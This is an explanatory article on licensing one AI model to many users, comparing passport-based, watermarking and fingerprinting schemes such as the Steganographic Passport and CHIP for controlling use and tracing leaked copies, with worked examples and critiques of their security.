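# Licensing One AI Model to Many Users: Controlling Use and Tracing Misuse

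## What licensing a model to many users requires

Licensing an AI model means allowing someone else to use it on stated terms. The model is a set of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training (billions of them in a large language model), and anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. The owner is the party that trained the model and grants licences to other people or organisations, called licensees. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) says that a licence must at a minimum name the two parties, the property, and the restrictions, such as "internal use only" or a limit to certain countries. It also warns that the owner has to enforce the licence by detecting breaches and then going to court or arbitration.

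An owner with five thousand licensees, unlike an owner with one, does not know whom to ask when the model turns up somewhere it should not be. Most techniques in this field try to solve this problem, either by making each licensee's copy recognisable or by making a copy useless to unauthorised users.

### Access or a copy

An owner can license a model as hosted access or as a distributed copy. With hosted access, the weights stay on a server that the owner or a cloud provider runs, and the licensee sends inputs and gets outputs. A licensee with a distributed copy receives the weights and runs them on its own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the steps between the two, from a chat app, to an interface that lets other software send requests (an API), to weights that anyone can download.

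Licensees may want their own copy of a model so that they can use it without showing their data to an outside company. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a hospital that runs a diagnostic model on patient records and a bank that screens its transactions for fraud. A developer who hosts the model instead can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over a copy once someone has downloaded it.

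The owner also cannot take the copy back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that an owner can open a closed model later, but open weights "cannot be retroactively closed". Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual seekers but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Those observations concern publicly released weights. A private licence gives the owner somewhat more control, because the owner knows who the recipients are and can require them by contract to delete the file when the term ends. But the owner cannot see whether they delete it, and the file can be copied as easily from a licensee's disk as from a public website, so the owner starts to lose control with the first copy sold.

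Commercial software often controls use by checking for a valid licence key and stopping if it finds none. Cheng and colleagues explain that this fails for a model because someone who holds the weights can delete the code that performs the check and run the original model. Lasting protection therefore has to be built into the weights and be hard to separate from the values that make the model useful. Cheng and colleagues also proved that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries.

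### Four aims

Research on protecting models pursues four aims, and papers do not always keep them apart.

A hidden mark that is the same in every copy (an ownership mark) is enough to prove whose model it is. In 2024 a team released a model called Llama3-V that turned out to derive, without attribution, from another group's openly available MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as an example of a licence violation. Anyone could have downloaded the original, so nobody needed to know which download the team had used. The dispute ended once the model's origin was clear, and the team withdrew it.

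Licence verification means checking that someone who presents a credential holds a licence. The person is present and cooperating, like a passenger showing a ticket, so the credential can contain all the evidence needed.

Tracing identifies the licensee who received a leaked copy, or the copy that produced a particular output. The person responsible doesn't want to be identified, so each copy has to carry a licensee mark, a hidden mark that differs from copy to copy. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple version in which the owner prepares a different set of secret test inputs for each user, and a leaked model performs well only on the set that belongs to the user who leaked it.

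Usage control is a technical barrier that lets the model work properly only for an authorised user. It acts before any misuse, whereas marks help only afterwards.

Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving modification as distinct capabilities, but the term "fingerprint" can obscure the distinction. Xu, Yue and colleagues use it for anything that establishes a model's identity, including traits that nobody added. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an identifier specific to one user. A fingerprint in the broader sense may be the same in every copy, in which case it cannot show which user a copy came from.

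Fei and colleagues separate two tracing questions that differ in difficulty. The first is whether a particular suspect's copy made an image. The second is whether any of the owner's copies made it and, if so, which one. In both cases, the owner compares the bits recovered from the image with the bits assigned to a licensee and accepts a match if enough of them agree. Suppose the mark has 32 bits and the owner requires at least 28 to agree. An unrelated image, whose recovered bits are effectively random, will match a given licensee about once in 100,000 times. If the owner searches through 10,000 licensees, the chance that at least one matches by accident rises to about nine per cent, so a threshold that is high enough for checking one suspect can be too low for a search.

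### Who misuses a model

A careless licensee may leak its copy of the model unintentionally, as when an employee of one of Mistral's business customers put an unreleased model online in January 2024. Tracing would help the owner find the source of the leak. Usage control would also help, as long as the credential did not leak with the file.

Resellers are harder to deal with because they hold the weights legitimately, can examine them at leisure, and have a motive to remove any mark before selling. They can also hand over their credential with the copy, so usage control doesn't stop that buyer. The licensor then has to rely on tracing, which requires a mark that survives deliberate attack, including by several licensees who combine their copies.

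Thieves may steal the model from a licensee. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case for models that run on phones and laptops, where an attacker may read the weights out of memory, reverse-engineer the app or exploit a weak supplier. Tracing a stolen copy then leads to the licensee who was robbed, which helps the owner fix the security weakness but is dangerous if the owner treats the mark as proof of guilt. Usage control is the natural defence, provided the thief did not also get the credential. If the thief then sells the model as their own work, the owner also needs proof of ownership.

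A licensee can break the use terms without passing the copy to anyone. This user has a valid credential and passes licence verification, along with any other control that checks only who is using the model. To detect the breach, the owner needs either hosted access with monitoring or marks in the copy's output. These marks have to come from the weights, because a licensee who runs the model also controls the software that picks each word and can switch off a watermark that this software adds, as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) notes. To prevent the breach, the owner would have to approve individual uses.

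### What it costs to tell copies apart

Three of these four cases call for tracing, which is impossible if the owner distributes the model in the simplest way, by giving every licensee the same file. Adding a licensee then takes only one more download, but a leaked copy is identical to everyone else's, so no analysis of it can show which licensee it came from. *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of an earlier method that kept the secret part of the model with the owner and gave all users the same plain version. That method serves any number of users but "loses the accountability".

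At the other extreme, the owner trains a separately marked model for each licensee, so N licensees require N training runs. Zhang and colleagues cite about $600,000 for training the image generator Stable Diffusion, which would come to $600 million for a thousand licensees. An owner would more likely take the finished model and train each copy a little further, which is far cheaper, but the total cost still grows with each licensee. Cui and colleagues raise two objections besides computing costs. Separate runs produce different weights, so licensees on the same terms may receive models of uneven quality. And if the owner instead trains all the users' marks into one model, the owner must settle the number of users and their identities before the first sale.

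So the research looks for a way to train once and then produce distinguishable copies, or at least distinguishable users, for very little.

### The technical ideas behind the methods

**Normalisation layers.** Many neural networks contain layers that bring the numbers passing through them back to a standard range. Such a layer subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale factor γ and adds a learned bias factor β:

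output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

If a layer receives the values 2 and 6, whose mean is 4 and standard deviation is 2, it normalizes them to −1 and 1. Multiplying by γ = 3 and adding β = 1 then gives −2 and 4. With γ = −3, the output is 4 and −2 instead. A few such factors therefore strongly affect the model, which makes them useful for controlling use because wrong factors can ruin the result. Their signs can also carry a hidden message, one bit per factor. Passport methods use both properties by computing some of the factors from a secret image or array, called the passport.

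**Hash functions.** A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-512, which Cui and colleagues use, gives 512 bits. Nobody can feasibly recover an input from its hash or find two inputs with the same hash. A tiny change to the input also scrambles the hash, so two passport images that differ in one pixel give hashes that match at only about half their bits. This makes forgery detectable. In *CHIP*, Xu, Cui and Chang (2025) attacked several hash-protected models with forged passports, and the forgeries' hashes matched about 50% of the required bits, the rate expected by chance.

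An **adapter** is a small trained addition to a model's weights. Instead of changing all one million numbers in a 1,000 by 1,000 table, the developer trains two thin tables, 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, which hold 8,000 numbers in total. The developer then merges the adapter by adding the product of the two thin tables to the original table, which keeps its size and shape.

A trigger is a secret input that makes a marked model reveal its mark. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, including a string such as "##" in the prompt made a language model answer "Yes." to any question. Each trigger can represent one bit, 1 if the copy reacts and 0 if it does not. Ten triggers can therefore distinguish about a thousand copies, and 28, the most Zhang and colleagues tried, can distinguish about 268 million.

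**White-box and black-box checks.** In a white-box check, the owner has the suspect model's weights and reads the mark from them, for instance from the signs of the scale factors. In a black-box check, the owner can only send inputs, including triggers, and look at the answers. Owners need black-box checks because someone who runs a stolen model as a paid online service will not hand over the weights. Fei and colleagues also describe a "box-free" check, which needs only an output, such as an image the owner found on a website.

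### What "without retraining" means

Many of these papers promise new licensees "without retraining", and the phrase covers quite different amounts of work.

| Method | One-time work | Work for each new licensee | Reported cost per licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Train the model with the owner's passport; train a network that hides one image in another | Hide the licensee's ID image in the passport; leave the weights alone | No training |
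| Zhang and colleagues | Train a marked and an unmarked version of each small adapter | Choose one version of each and combine them with the model | 4.43 milliseconds |
| Fei and colleagues | Fine-tune part of an image generator; train a network that turns bits into scale and bias factors | Compute the factors from the licensee's bits | No training or fine-tuning |
| Xu, Cui and Chang | Train a master model with the owner's passport | Adjust a new passport and a small part of the network for 5,000 steps, without training data | About 1.3 to 2.1 minutes |

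*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* describes an adapter method in which the owner trains a bank of adapters once and merges a different selection into each copy of the model.

Every method in the table needs special training before the first sale, and "without retraining" refers only to what comes after. Zhang and colleagues' preparation took between 21 minutes and 2.3 hours with ten-bit marks. Xu, Cui and Chang's master models took more than three times as long to train as unprotected ones. For one of their image classifiers, the time they report per pass through the data adds up to about 106 minutes of training, compared with two minutes for each licensee's copy afterwards. But they timed batches of only five copies, and their procedure pushes each new passport away from all the earlier ones, so it is unclear how long the five-thousandth copy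 would take.

Cui and colleagues' method customizes the least for each licensee and gives the owner the least to trace. It leaves the weights untouched, so all licensees hold the same model and differ only in their passports. A licensee can prove a right to use the model by presenting a passport, but the owner cannot trace a copy found without one to a particular licensee.

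## One trained model with a separate credential for each user

In 2024, Cui and colleagues introduced a method that gives each licensee a different passport for the same trained model. Researchers first designed passports to settle disputes over who owns a model, and later used them for licensing. That history explains most of how the method works, and what it cannot do.

### The passport layer

*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) introduced passports as a defence against ambiguity attacks, in which someone forges a second mark so that two parties can claim the same model. Earlier marks were easy to forge. In one method, the owner hides a string of bits in the weights and reads it back with a secret array. Without changing the weights, an attacker can search for another array that reads out a different string. Fan and colleagues forged 256-bit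 marks this way in about 50 seconds, without any training data, and all of them passed the ownership check. The model worked equally well whichever mark a claimant produced, so its behaviour did not show which was false.

Their remedy was to make the model work badly with the wrong credential. An ordinary normalisation layer stores its scale factor γ and bias factor β. A passport layer computes them from two secret arrays, p_γ and p_β, and from the weights W of the neighbouring convolution layer:

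γ = Avg(W ∗ p_γ)

β = Avg(W ∗ p_β)

Here ∗ is convolution, which the layer also applies to its ordinary input, and Avg averages the result into one number per channel. In a simplified example where W has the weights (2, −1), the correct passport (2, 1) gives γ = 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. Someone who presents the passport (1, 5) instead gets γ = 2·1 − 1·5 = −3, which reverses the sign of everything the layer scales.

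In a full network these errors add up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a model with its valid passport was about as accurate as an unprotected one. With forged passports its accuracy dropped to about 10%, the same as guessing.

Fan and colleagues also used the signs of the scale factors to carry a hidden message. They assigned each factor a bit b, either +1 or −1, and added a penalty during training:

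penalty = max(0.1 − γ·b, 0)

If b is +1, a factor of 0.3 adds nothing to the training penalty and a factor of −0.3 adds 0.4, so training pushes the factor to take the same sign as b. Later changes to the model seldom reverse that sign.

### Why a new passport meant a new training run

The weights W in a passport layer process the model's ordinary input and also turn the passport into the right scale factors. Training finds weights that do both for one particular passport.

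In the small example, the owner could make the passport (1, 5) give γ = 3 by changing the weights to −2 and 1. But the ordinary input passes through those weights too, so the owner would have to retrain the rest of the model to work with them. The weights 4/3 and 1/3 give γ = 3 for both passports. An owner could look for a compromise like this during training, but only by choosing all the passports beforehand, so adding a customer later requires a new training run.

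In the simplest of the three schemes that Fan and colleagues proposed, the owner distributes the passport with the model. This gives some usage control, because the weights are useless without the passport. The scheme also makes the model about 10% slower to run and requires every user to keep the passport secret. Everyone with the same trained model has the same passport, so the owner can't use it to tell licensees apart without training a separate model for each.

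Their other two schemes drop the passport from the released model. The owner trains two versions of each protected layer side by side. One has ordinary stored factors and the other computes its factors from the passport, while both share the remaining weights. Licensees get only the ordinary version. If a dispute arises, the owner puts the passport version back into the suspect model and shows that it works and that the signs spell out the right message. (One of the two schemes adds secret trigger inputs, so that the owner can make a preliminary check without seeing the weights.)

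Training two versions together caused problems with batch normalisation, the most widely used kind of normalisation. It relies on averages of the mean and standard deviation collected during training, which differ between the two versions, and a shared average suits neither. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, gave each version its own averages. On CIFAR-10, the unprotected image classifier ResNet-18 reached 95.15% accuracy. The released version reached 94.25% with their method and only 21.99% with the 2019 method. Fan and colleagues had avoided the problem by switching to another kind of normalisation, but that switch alone lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on the harder CIFAR-100.

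Passport-free release therefore became practical. It is convenient for licensees, who receive a normal model and have no passport to keep secret. But Cui and colleagues criticise it for losing accountability, because anyone who obtains the file can run it and no licensee has a credential to show.

### Forged passports

Passports can also be forged. *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has seen the genuine passport. A former employee might have taken it, or the owner might have shown it in public to win an earlier dispute. Starting from the genuine passport, the attacker searches for an image that looks quite different but gives nearly the same scale and bias factors. The model works well with this forged passport, which also produces the correct signs. The forgery passes every check in the older schemes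 because their hidden message was text the owner chose, with no link to the passport.

Liu and colleagues added that link. In their method the signs have to spell out the hash of the passport itself. A forger who wants to keep the existing signs now needs a second image with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find. The forger can only hope for a lucky match, and the probability that at least k of n signs agree by luck is

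P = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ C(n, i), summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signs out of n. Even 87% agreement across 512 signs would occur less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

But the hash made licensing harder. Each passport now determines its own set of signs, and the signs constrain the weights. Xu and colleagues point out in the CHIP paper that an owner who wants N passports has to train N models from scratch.

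An attacker may not need the genuine passport. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, first showed that the same model can work with many different sets of scale factors. When they restarted a ResNet-18's factors from other combinations of signs and retrained, accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the final signs matched the owner's. They then built an attack that finds such substitutes by training small extra components on a tenth of the training images. On CIFAR-10 the attacked models came within 2.7 percentage points of their original accuracy, but on Caltech-256, a harder dataset, a model with ten passport layers lost 7.6 points.

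This result matters for usage control as well as ownership, because the attack turns weights that need a passport into a model that works without one. A thief with a modest amount of similar data could therefore use the model without ever having its passport. Chen and colleagues suggested either placing the passport layers at secret random locations or moving the protection from the weights to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

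### How the Steganographic Passport works

Steganography means hiding a message inside another, ordinary-looking one. Cui and colleagues use it to separate two functions that earlier passports combined. The owner keeps one passport private to prove ownership and gives each licensee a near-copy with the licensee's identity hidden inside. Only the owner's passport affects training, so the owner can add licensees later without changing the weights.

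**Fixing the signs.** The owner chooses a pair of passport images, p_o, and hashes one of them with SHA-512. Changing every 0 in the result to −1 gives a string of signs ξ:

ξ = SGN(SHA-512(p_o))

A layer that needs fewer than 512 signs uses part of the string, and a larger layer repeats it. During training, a signature loss pushes the model to carry these signs:

L_s = Σ max(ε − ξ · Π(p_o) · γ_p, 0), with ε = 0.1

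Here Π(p_o) is the average of the passport's values after the passport has passed through the model up to that layer. A small two-layer network turns this average into the scale factor γ_p. The loss works like the 2019 penalty, except that it acts on the product of the two quantities. An attacker who retrains the small network to flip signs, as in the 2023 attack, then also disturbs the network's fit with the convolution weights.

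**Tying the two branches together.** As in passport-aware normalisation, each protected layer has two branches. Licensees use the deployment branch, and the owner keeps the verification branch. If x is the normalised input, the branches compute

deployment: γ·x + β

verification: γ_p·(γ_t·x + β_t) + β_p

where γ_p and β_p come from the passport and γ_t and β_t are extra learned factors. Multiplying out the verification formula gives a scale of γ_p·γ_t and a bias of γ_p·β_t + β_p. The balance loss penalises any difference between these and the deployment factors:

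L_b = Σ ( |γ − γ_t·γ_p| + |β − (β_t·γ_p + β_p)| )

Suppose the passport gives γ_p = 2 and β_p = 0, and the learned factors are γ_t = 1.5 and β_t = 0.5. The verification branch then has a scale of 3 and a bias of 1. If the deployment branch has the same values, the loss is zero and the branches behave identically. A forged passport that gives γ_p = −2 changes the verification branch's scale to −3 and its bias to −1 but doesn't change the deployment branch. The owner can treat the resulting disagreement between the branches as a sign of tampering.

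The owner trains the model to minimise the sum of these two losses and the ordinary prediction error of both branches, then removes the verification branch and licenses the rest of the model.

**Hiding the licensee's identity.** A separate network H, which the owner also trains only once, takes the owner's passport and an identity image I_u that the licensee supplies, such as a photograph. It returns the licensee's passport p_u:

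p_u = H(p_o, I_u)

The network is invertible, meaning that it can also run backwards. Given the licensee's passport and a secret key k, which is another image, it recovers the identity image:

I′_u = H⁻¹(p_u, k)

Cui and colleagues built H from eight blocks with the same design. They trained it to keep p_u close to p_o and the recovered image close to the original. Adding a licensee takes one forward pass through H.

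A licensee's passport looks the same as the owner's, so it would run the verification branch just as well. But its hash is completely different and doesn't match the signs in the weights, so a licensee cannot use it to claim ownership.

### Five tests

To check a suspect model, the owner needs its weights. The owner puts the passport-derived factors back into the protected layers and runs three ownership tests. The two licence tests compare images, and they count only if the model has passed the ownership tests.

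| Test | What the owner compares | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Accuracy of the deployment and verification branches | Gap below 0.05 percentage points |
| Fidelity | Accuracy of the verification branch | Above a minimum set for each task |
| Signature | Signs in the model and hash of the owner's passport | At least 93% agreement; 100% before release |
| Passport similarity | Licensee's passport and owner's passport | Above 39 dB |
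| Identity similarity | Recovered identity image and the original | Above 41 dB |

The decibel figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios, a standard measure of how closely two images match:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

At 41 dB, pixels typically differ by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, and at 39 dB by about 2.9.

Cui and colleagues also require the owner to disclose evidence of passing the ownership tests before distributing the model. Without that step, someone who stole the genuine passport could present it as their own, and the hash would match.

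### How well the tests hold up

Cui and colleagues tested the method on two small image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, using the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 datasets. With the genuine passport, the average accuracy gap between the branches was 0.01 percentage points for AlexNet and 0.00 for ResNet-18, compared with 1.24 and 0.38 for trapdoor normalisation. Protection lowered ResNet-18's average accuracy from 73.60% to 71.73% and hardly affected AlexNet's.

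The tiny gap matters because the integrity test allows only 0.05 points, but a later replication did not reproduce it. Xu and colleagues ran the published code on the same two classifiers and four datasets, with two kinds of normalisation. With the genuine passport, the gap exceeded 0.05 points in 15 of the 16 combinations, and for one AlexNet model it was 3.25 points. The owner of such a model would fail the integrity test even with the genuine passport, and would have to relax the limit. All three researchers had also worked on the Steganographic Passport, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the larger gaps.

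**Ambiguity attacks.** The hash stops the forgery that Liu and colleagues described. In Xu and colleagues' forgery tests, an attacker with the genuine passport and 30% of the training data kept the model accurate and matched all the signs, but failed the hash check.

The hash doesn't stop an attacker who picks a new passport, computes its hash and retrains the model to carry the new signs. Cui and colleagues tested this by adapting the 2023 attack, assuming the attacker had both branches and 10% of the training data. All of the attacker's signs matched in three of eight cases, and at least 96.75% matched in the others. Poor accuracy usually exposed the forgery. The verification branch's accuracy fell to an average of 57.91% on ResNet-18 and 14.48% on AlexNet, lower than for any earlier passport method.

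These averages include one forgery that nearly worked. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the forged passport matched every sign and reached 92.87% accuracy, against 94.89% for the genuine one. The clearest evidence against it was a 1.83-point gap between the branches, which is far above the 0.05 limit but below some of the gaps Xu and colleagues measured with genuine passports. A single limit loose enough to accept all those genuine models would also accept this forgery, so an owner would have to set a separate limit for each model.

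Resistance also depends on the activation function, the rule each layer applies to its output. The main experiments used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With leaky ReLU, a variant that lets small negative values through, the forged verification branch reached 91.93% on CIFAR-10. With the sigmoid function, it reached only 17.76%.

**Fine-tuning.** Someone who takes a model may train it further to adapt it to a new task or to erase the mark. After Cui and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on new datasets for 100 passes through the data, an average of 97.03% of the signs survived, and all eight models stayed above the 93% threshold. The 2019 passport layer kept slightly more of its signs, at 98.58%.

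Xu and colleagues got weaker results here too, though two of their four pairs of datasets were different. Average survival was about 87% for both classifiers, and only two of the eight AlexNet models reached 93%. A model with 87% survival falls below the signature test's fixed pass mark, even though that much agreement is far beyond chance and most of the evidence of origin remains.

The method also makes fine-tuning less effective. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 64.13% accuracy, compared with 73.81% for the 2019 method. Cui and colleagues consider this a deterrent to thieves, but an honest licensee who wants to adapt the model would also lose about ten points.

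With the true key, the recovered identity image matched the original at 41.47 dB. False keys made of random noise averaged 15.68 dB over 100 trials, and false keys drawn from the same collection of texture photographs as the true key gave 35.89 dB. Cui and colleagues set the pass mark of 41 dB after seeing these results. The image recovered with the true key passed by only 0.47 dB, and one image is too few to estimate how often an honest licensee would fail.

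At the false-key figure of 35.89 dB, pixels are off by about four brightness levels out of 255, so a person could probably still make out the picture. The key therefore helps the owner reject imprecise matches, but it may not hide a licensee's identity from someone who has stolen the hiding network.

Forging a licence was harder than reading one. Cui and colleagues tried to alter 100 genuine licensee passports so that they would reveal an attacker's identity image. As the attacker's image became clearer, the passport differed more from the owner's, and no attempt passed both licence tests. Attempts to forge the secret key also failed.

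### Whether it makes licensees accountable

The scheme works well when the licensee cooperates. An owner who finds a company running the model can ask for the company's passport. If the company produces one, the owner recovers the identity image and confirms the licence. If it cannot, the owner can prove that the model is theirs and treat the company as unlicensed. The owner can do this for any number of licensees with one set of weights.

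Cui and colleagues go further and claim that their passports make it possible to "hold authorized users accountable for misuse of their licensed models". To do that, the owner must know which user is responsible, and the passport identifies that user only if someone presents it. The licensed model contains only the deployment branch, which runs without a passport, so a licensee who leaks the weights has no reason to include one.

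The owner also cannot identify the leaker by asking every licensee to present a passport, because the leaker still has a valid one. A careless leaker might post the passport file with the weights, and the owner could then read the name in it, but that would show whose passport it was, not who posted it. Harmful outputs are also hard to trace to a user, because identical models give identical answers to the same input.

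Xu and colleagues acknowledged a year later that the Steganographic Passport "fails to bind a distributed model to a unique passport". Their own method, CHIP, gives each licensee slightly different weights that work only with that licensee's passport.

The 2024 scheme controls use only under hosted access, where the server can refuse requests that arrive without a valid passport. The model's owner cannot refuse requests to a distributed copy. But an owner who runs the server could get the same control from ordinary accounts and access keys, which need no special training and do not affect the model's accuracy.

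The passport's one advantage over an access key is that it connects the licensee to the secret image whose hash is in the weights. But only the owner can check that connection, because the check requires both the owner's passport and the secret key. A licence document with the owner's digital signature could name the licensee and the model, and anyone could verify it without learning a secret.

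## Copies that work only with their own licensee's credential

CHIP, which Xu and colleagues published in May 2025, gives each licensee a slightly different copy of the model and a credential, called a passport, that works only with that copy. With the wrong passport, the copy's answers are nearly useless. Each licensee also gets a certificate, a long number that links the passport to the owner's mark.

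Earlier hash-protected schemes needed a separate training run for each new passport. CHIP avoids this by keeping the same set of signs for every passport. It uses a hash function that lets only the owner find many inputs with the same hash.

### Chameleon hashes

Krawczyk and Rabin (2000), in *Chameleon Hashing and Signatures*, named such a function a chameleon hash. It takes a message m and an extra number r, and anyone can compute it from a public key y:

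CH(m, r) = gᵐ · yʳ mod p

The owner computes the public key y from a secret key x as y = gˣ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by the prime number p.

Take p = 23, g = 2 and x = 3, so that y = 2³ = 8. The message 5 with r = 4 then has the hash 2⁵ · 8⁴ mod 23 = 18. Since 8 is 2³, the product is 2 to the power 5 + 3·4 = 17. Someone who knows the secret key can see that lowering m by 3 and raising r by 1 leaves this exponent at 17, so the message 2 with r = 5 also has the hash 18. For any new message m′, the number that restores the old hash is

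r′ = (m + x·r − m′)/x mod q

where q is the number of different powers of g, 11 in this example.

Without the secret key, a forger would have to work out x from y. That is easy when p is 23 but infeasible when p has hundreds of digits.

### Marking the master model

The owner chooses a passport p_o and a copyright text. (The example in Xu and colleagues' code is "Copyright to Alice".) Written as an integer, the text becomes the owner's certificate, r_o. The signature that the model will carry is

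ξ = SGN(CH(PK, m_o, r_o)), with m_o = SHA-512(p_oγ)

where p_oγ is the half of the passport that produces the scale factors, PK is the public key and SGN changes every 0 to −1. During training, a penalty pushes the signs of Avg(W ∗ p_oγ) to match ξ, much as in earlier passport methods.

Each protected layer again has two branches, only one of which needs a passport. Cui and colleagues gave licensees the passport-free branch. In CHIP, the owner keeps the master model with both branches and distributes copies with only the passport branch.

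For this to control use, a wrong passport has to fail, and in earlier designs it sometimes didn't. The convolution, the averaging and the small two-layer network that follows them smooth out differences, so two passports can produce similar scale factors. Xu and colleagues therefore added a skip connection, a path that carries the passport directly to the factors:

γ = Ada(p_γ) + TLP(Avg(W ∗ p_γ))

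β = Ada(p_β) + TLP(Avg(W ∗ p_β))

Ada shrinks the passport to one number per channel, and the skip connection adds that number to the output of TLP, the two-layer network. Suppose TLP outputs 1.0 for the right passport and 1.1 for a wrong one. Without the skip connection, the wrong passport would work almost perfectly. If Ada outputs 0.5 for the right passport and −1.5 for the wrong one, the sums are 1.5 and −0.4, so the wrong passport reverses the factor's sign. In a version trained without the skip connection, one user's passport reached 92.51% accuracy on another user's copy.

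A balance loss also keeps the factors of the two branches close together. Protection had little effect on accuracy. Averaged over four image datasets and two kinds of normalisation, the passport branch reached 72.02% on ResNet-18 and 67.64% on AlexNet, compared with 71.69% and 67.79% for unprotected models.

### Making a copy for each licensee

The owner gives each licensee a triplet of a copy, a passport and a licensee certificate. To make one, the owner starts from the master model and its passport, then adjusts only a new passport and the two-layer networks. For licensee j, this procedure minimises

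L_s + L_bal

while maximising the distance from all existing passports:

Dis(p_o, p_j) + Σ Dis(p_k, p_j), summed over the earlier licensees k

The signature loss L_s keeps the signs in place. The balance loss L_bal keeps the copy's scale and bias factors close to those of the master's passport-free branch. Because the master already stores these target values, the owner needs no training images. Xu and colleagues adapted the procedure from the attack in which a forger searches for a very different passport that still works.

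Finally, the owner hashes the new passport with SHA-512 and uses the secret key to compute a certificate r_j that restores the old chameleon hash. Every licensee's passport and certificate therefore lead to the same signature ξ.

Xu and colleagues made five copies of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With the matching passport, each copy's accuracy was close to the 95.00% of an unprotected model, but it fell below 21% with another licensee's passport. They also applied CHIP to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules described as atoms and bonds. The protected models stayed within half a percentage point of the unprotected ones on all four datasets.

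The control test covers only 20 mismatched pairs of copy and passport. With 5,000 licensees, there would be almost 25 million such pairs. A few accidental matches would let some licensees run each other's copies and would make tracing ambiguous.

The distance term also grows with the number of customers, so the five-thousandth passport needs 5,000 comparisons at every optimisation step. Each comparison takes little compute, though, and an owner could probably use a random sample of earlier passports instead. Licensees also get a slower model, since the passport branch takes about a third longer to run than an unprotected model.

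### Proving ownership and tracing a copy

In a dispute, the owner gives a court or another authority the passport, certificate, signature and passport branch. The authority puts that branch into the suspect model and runs four tests.

| Test | What the authority checks | Who can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The model is accurate enough with the passport | Owner and licensees |
| Signature | At least 95% of the signs in the model match the claimed signature | Owner and licensees |
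| Passport hash | At least 95% of the signs match the chameleon hash of the passport and certificate | Owner and licensees |
| Licensor | The certificate decodes to a readable copyright text | Owner only |

The licensor test separates the owner from the licensees because a certificate computed with the secret key decodes to gibberish.

To trace the copy, the owner then tries the stored passports on it one by one. The passport that restores the copy's accuracy identifies the licensee. This search is quick for models this small. A protected ResNet-18 took about 0.93 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test images once, so trying 5,000 passports would take about 78 minutes.

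In Xu and colleagues' forgery tests, passports forged from a genuine one matched every sign in CHIP models but failed the hash test, as they did with the Steganographic Passport. The forgeries also lowered CHIP's accuracy by an average of 13.68 percentage points but hardly affected the older schemes. An AlexNet on CIFAR-10 still kept 82.36% accuracy, so the accuracy loss alone would not expose every forgery, and detection depends mainly on the hash test.

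The signature also survived further training. After Xu and colleagues retrained copies on new datasets for 100 passes, the copies kept an average of 98.01% of the signs on AlexNet and 98.95% on ResNet-18. Older passport methods that use a two-layer network kept about 87%. The comparison somewhat favours CHIP, because its copies trained with the passport branch in use while the other models trained without theirs.

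Pruning, which deletes part of the weights, did more damage. With 80% of the weights removed, more than 80% of the signs in ResNet-18 still matched. The signature test requires 95%, so a model pruned this heavily could fail it.

### Exposed keys

Krawczyk and Rabin designed chameleon hashes for a different purpose. A supplier could sign an offer so that the customer could rely on it but couldn't prove its contents to a competitor. The customer held the secret key and could forge other offers with the same hash, so a competitor had no reason to believe what the customer showed. If the customer took a forgery to court, the supplier could produce the genuine offer. The two together revealed the secret key and proved the forgery:

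x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) mod q

In the example above, the pairs (5, 4) and (2, 5) give x = (5 − 2)/(5 − 4) = 3.

Xu and colleagues cite Krawczyk and Rabin's work and base CHIP's security on the same discrete logarithm problem. In CHIP, the owner gives every customer a colliding pair, made up of a passport and a certificate. If CHIP uses Krawczyk and Rabin's original formula unchanged, any two licensees can calculate the owner's secret key by comparing their pairs. A single licensee could do the same after the owner presents the master passport and certificate in open court.

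A forger with the secret key could compute a valid certificate for any passport, so a forged passport would pass the hash test. The licensor test would still be hard to pass, because the forger would have to start from a readable certificate, calculate which message fits it, and then find a passport with exactly that SHA-512 hash.

Derler, Samelin and Slamanig's *Bringing Order to Chaos* describes a chameleon hash that stays secure even after an attacker has seen many collisions. CHIP would need some redesign to use it, because the extra number r would become a cryptographic proof and the owner could no longer store the copyright text in it.

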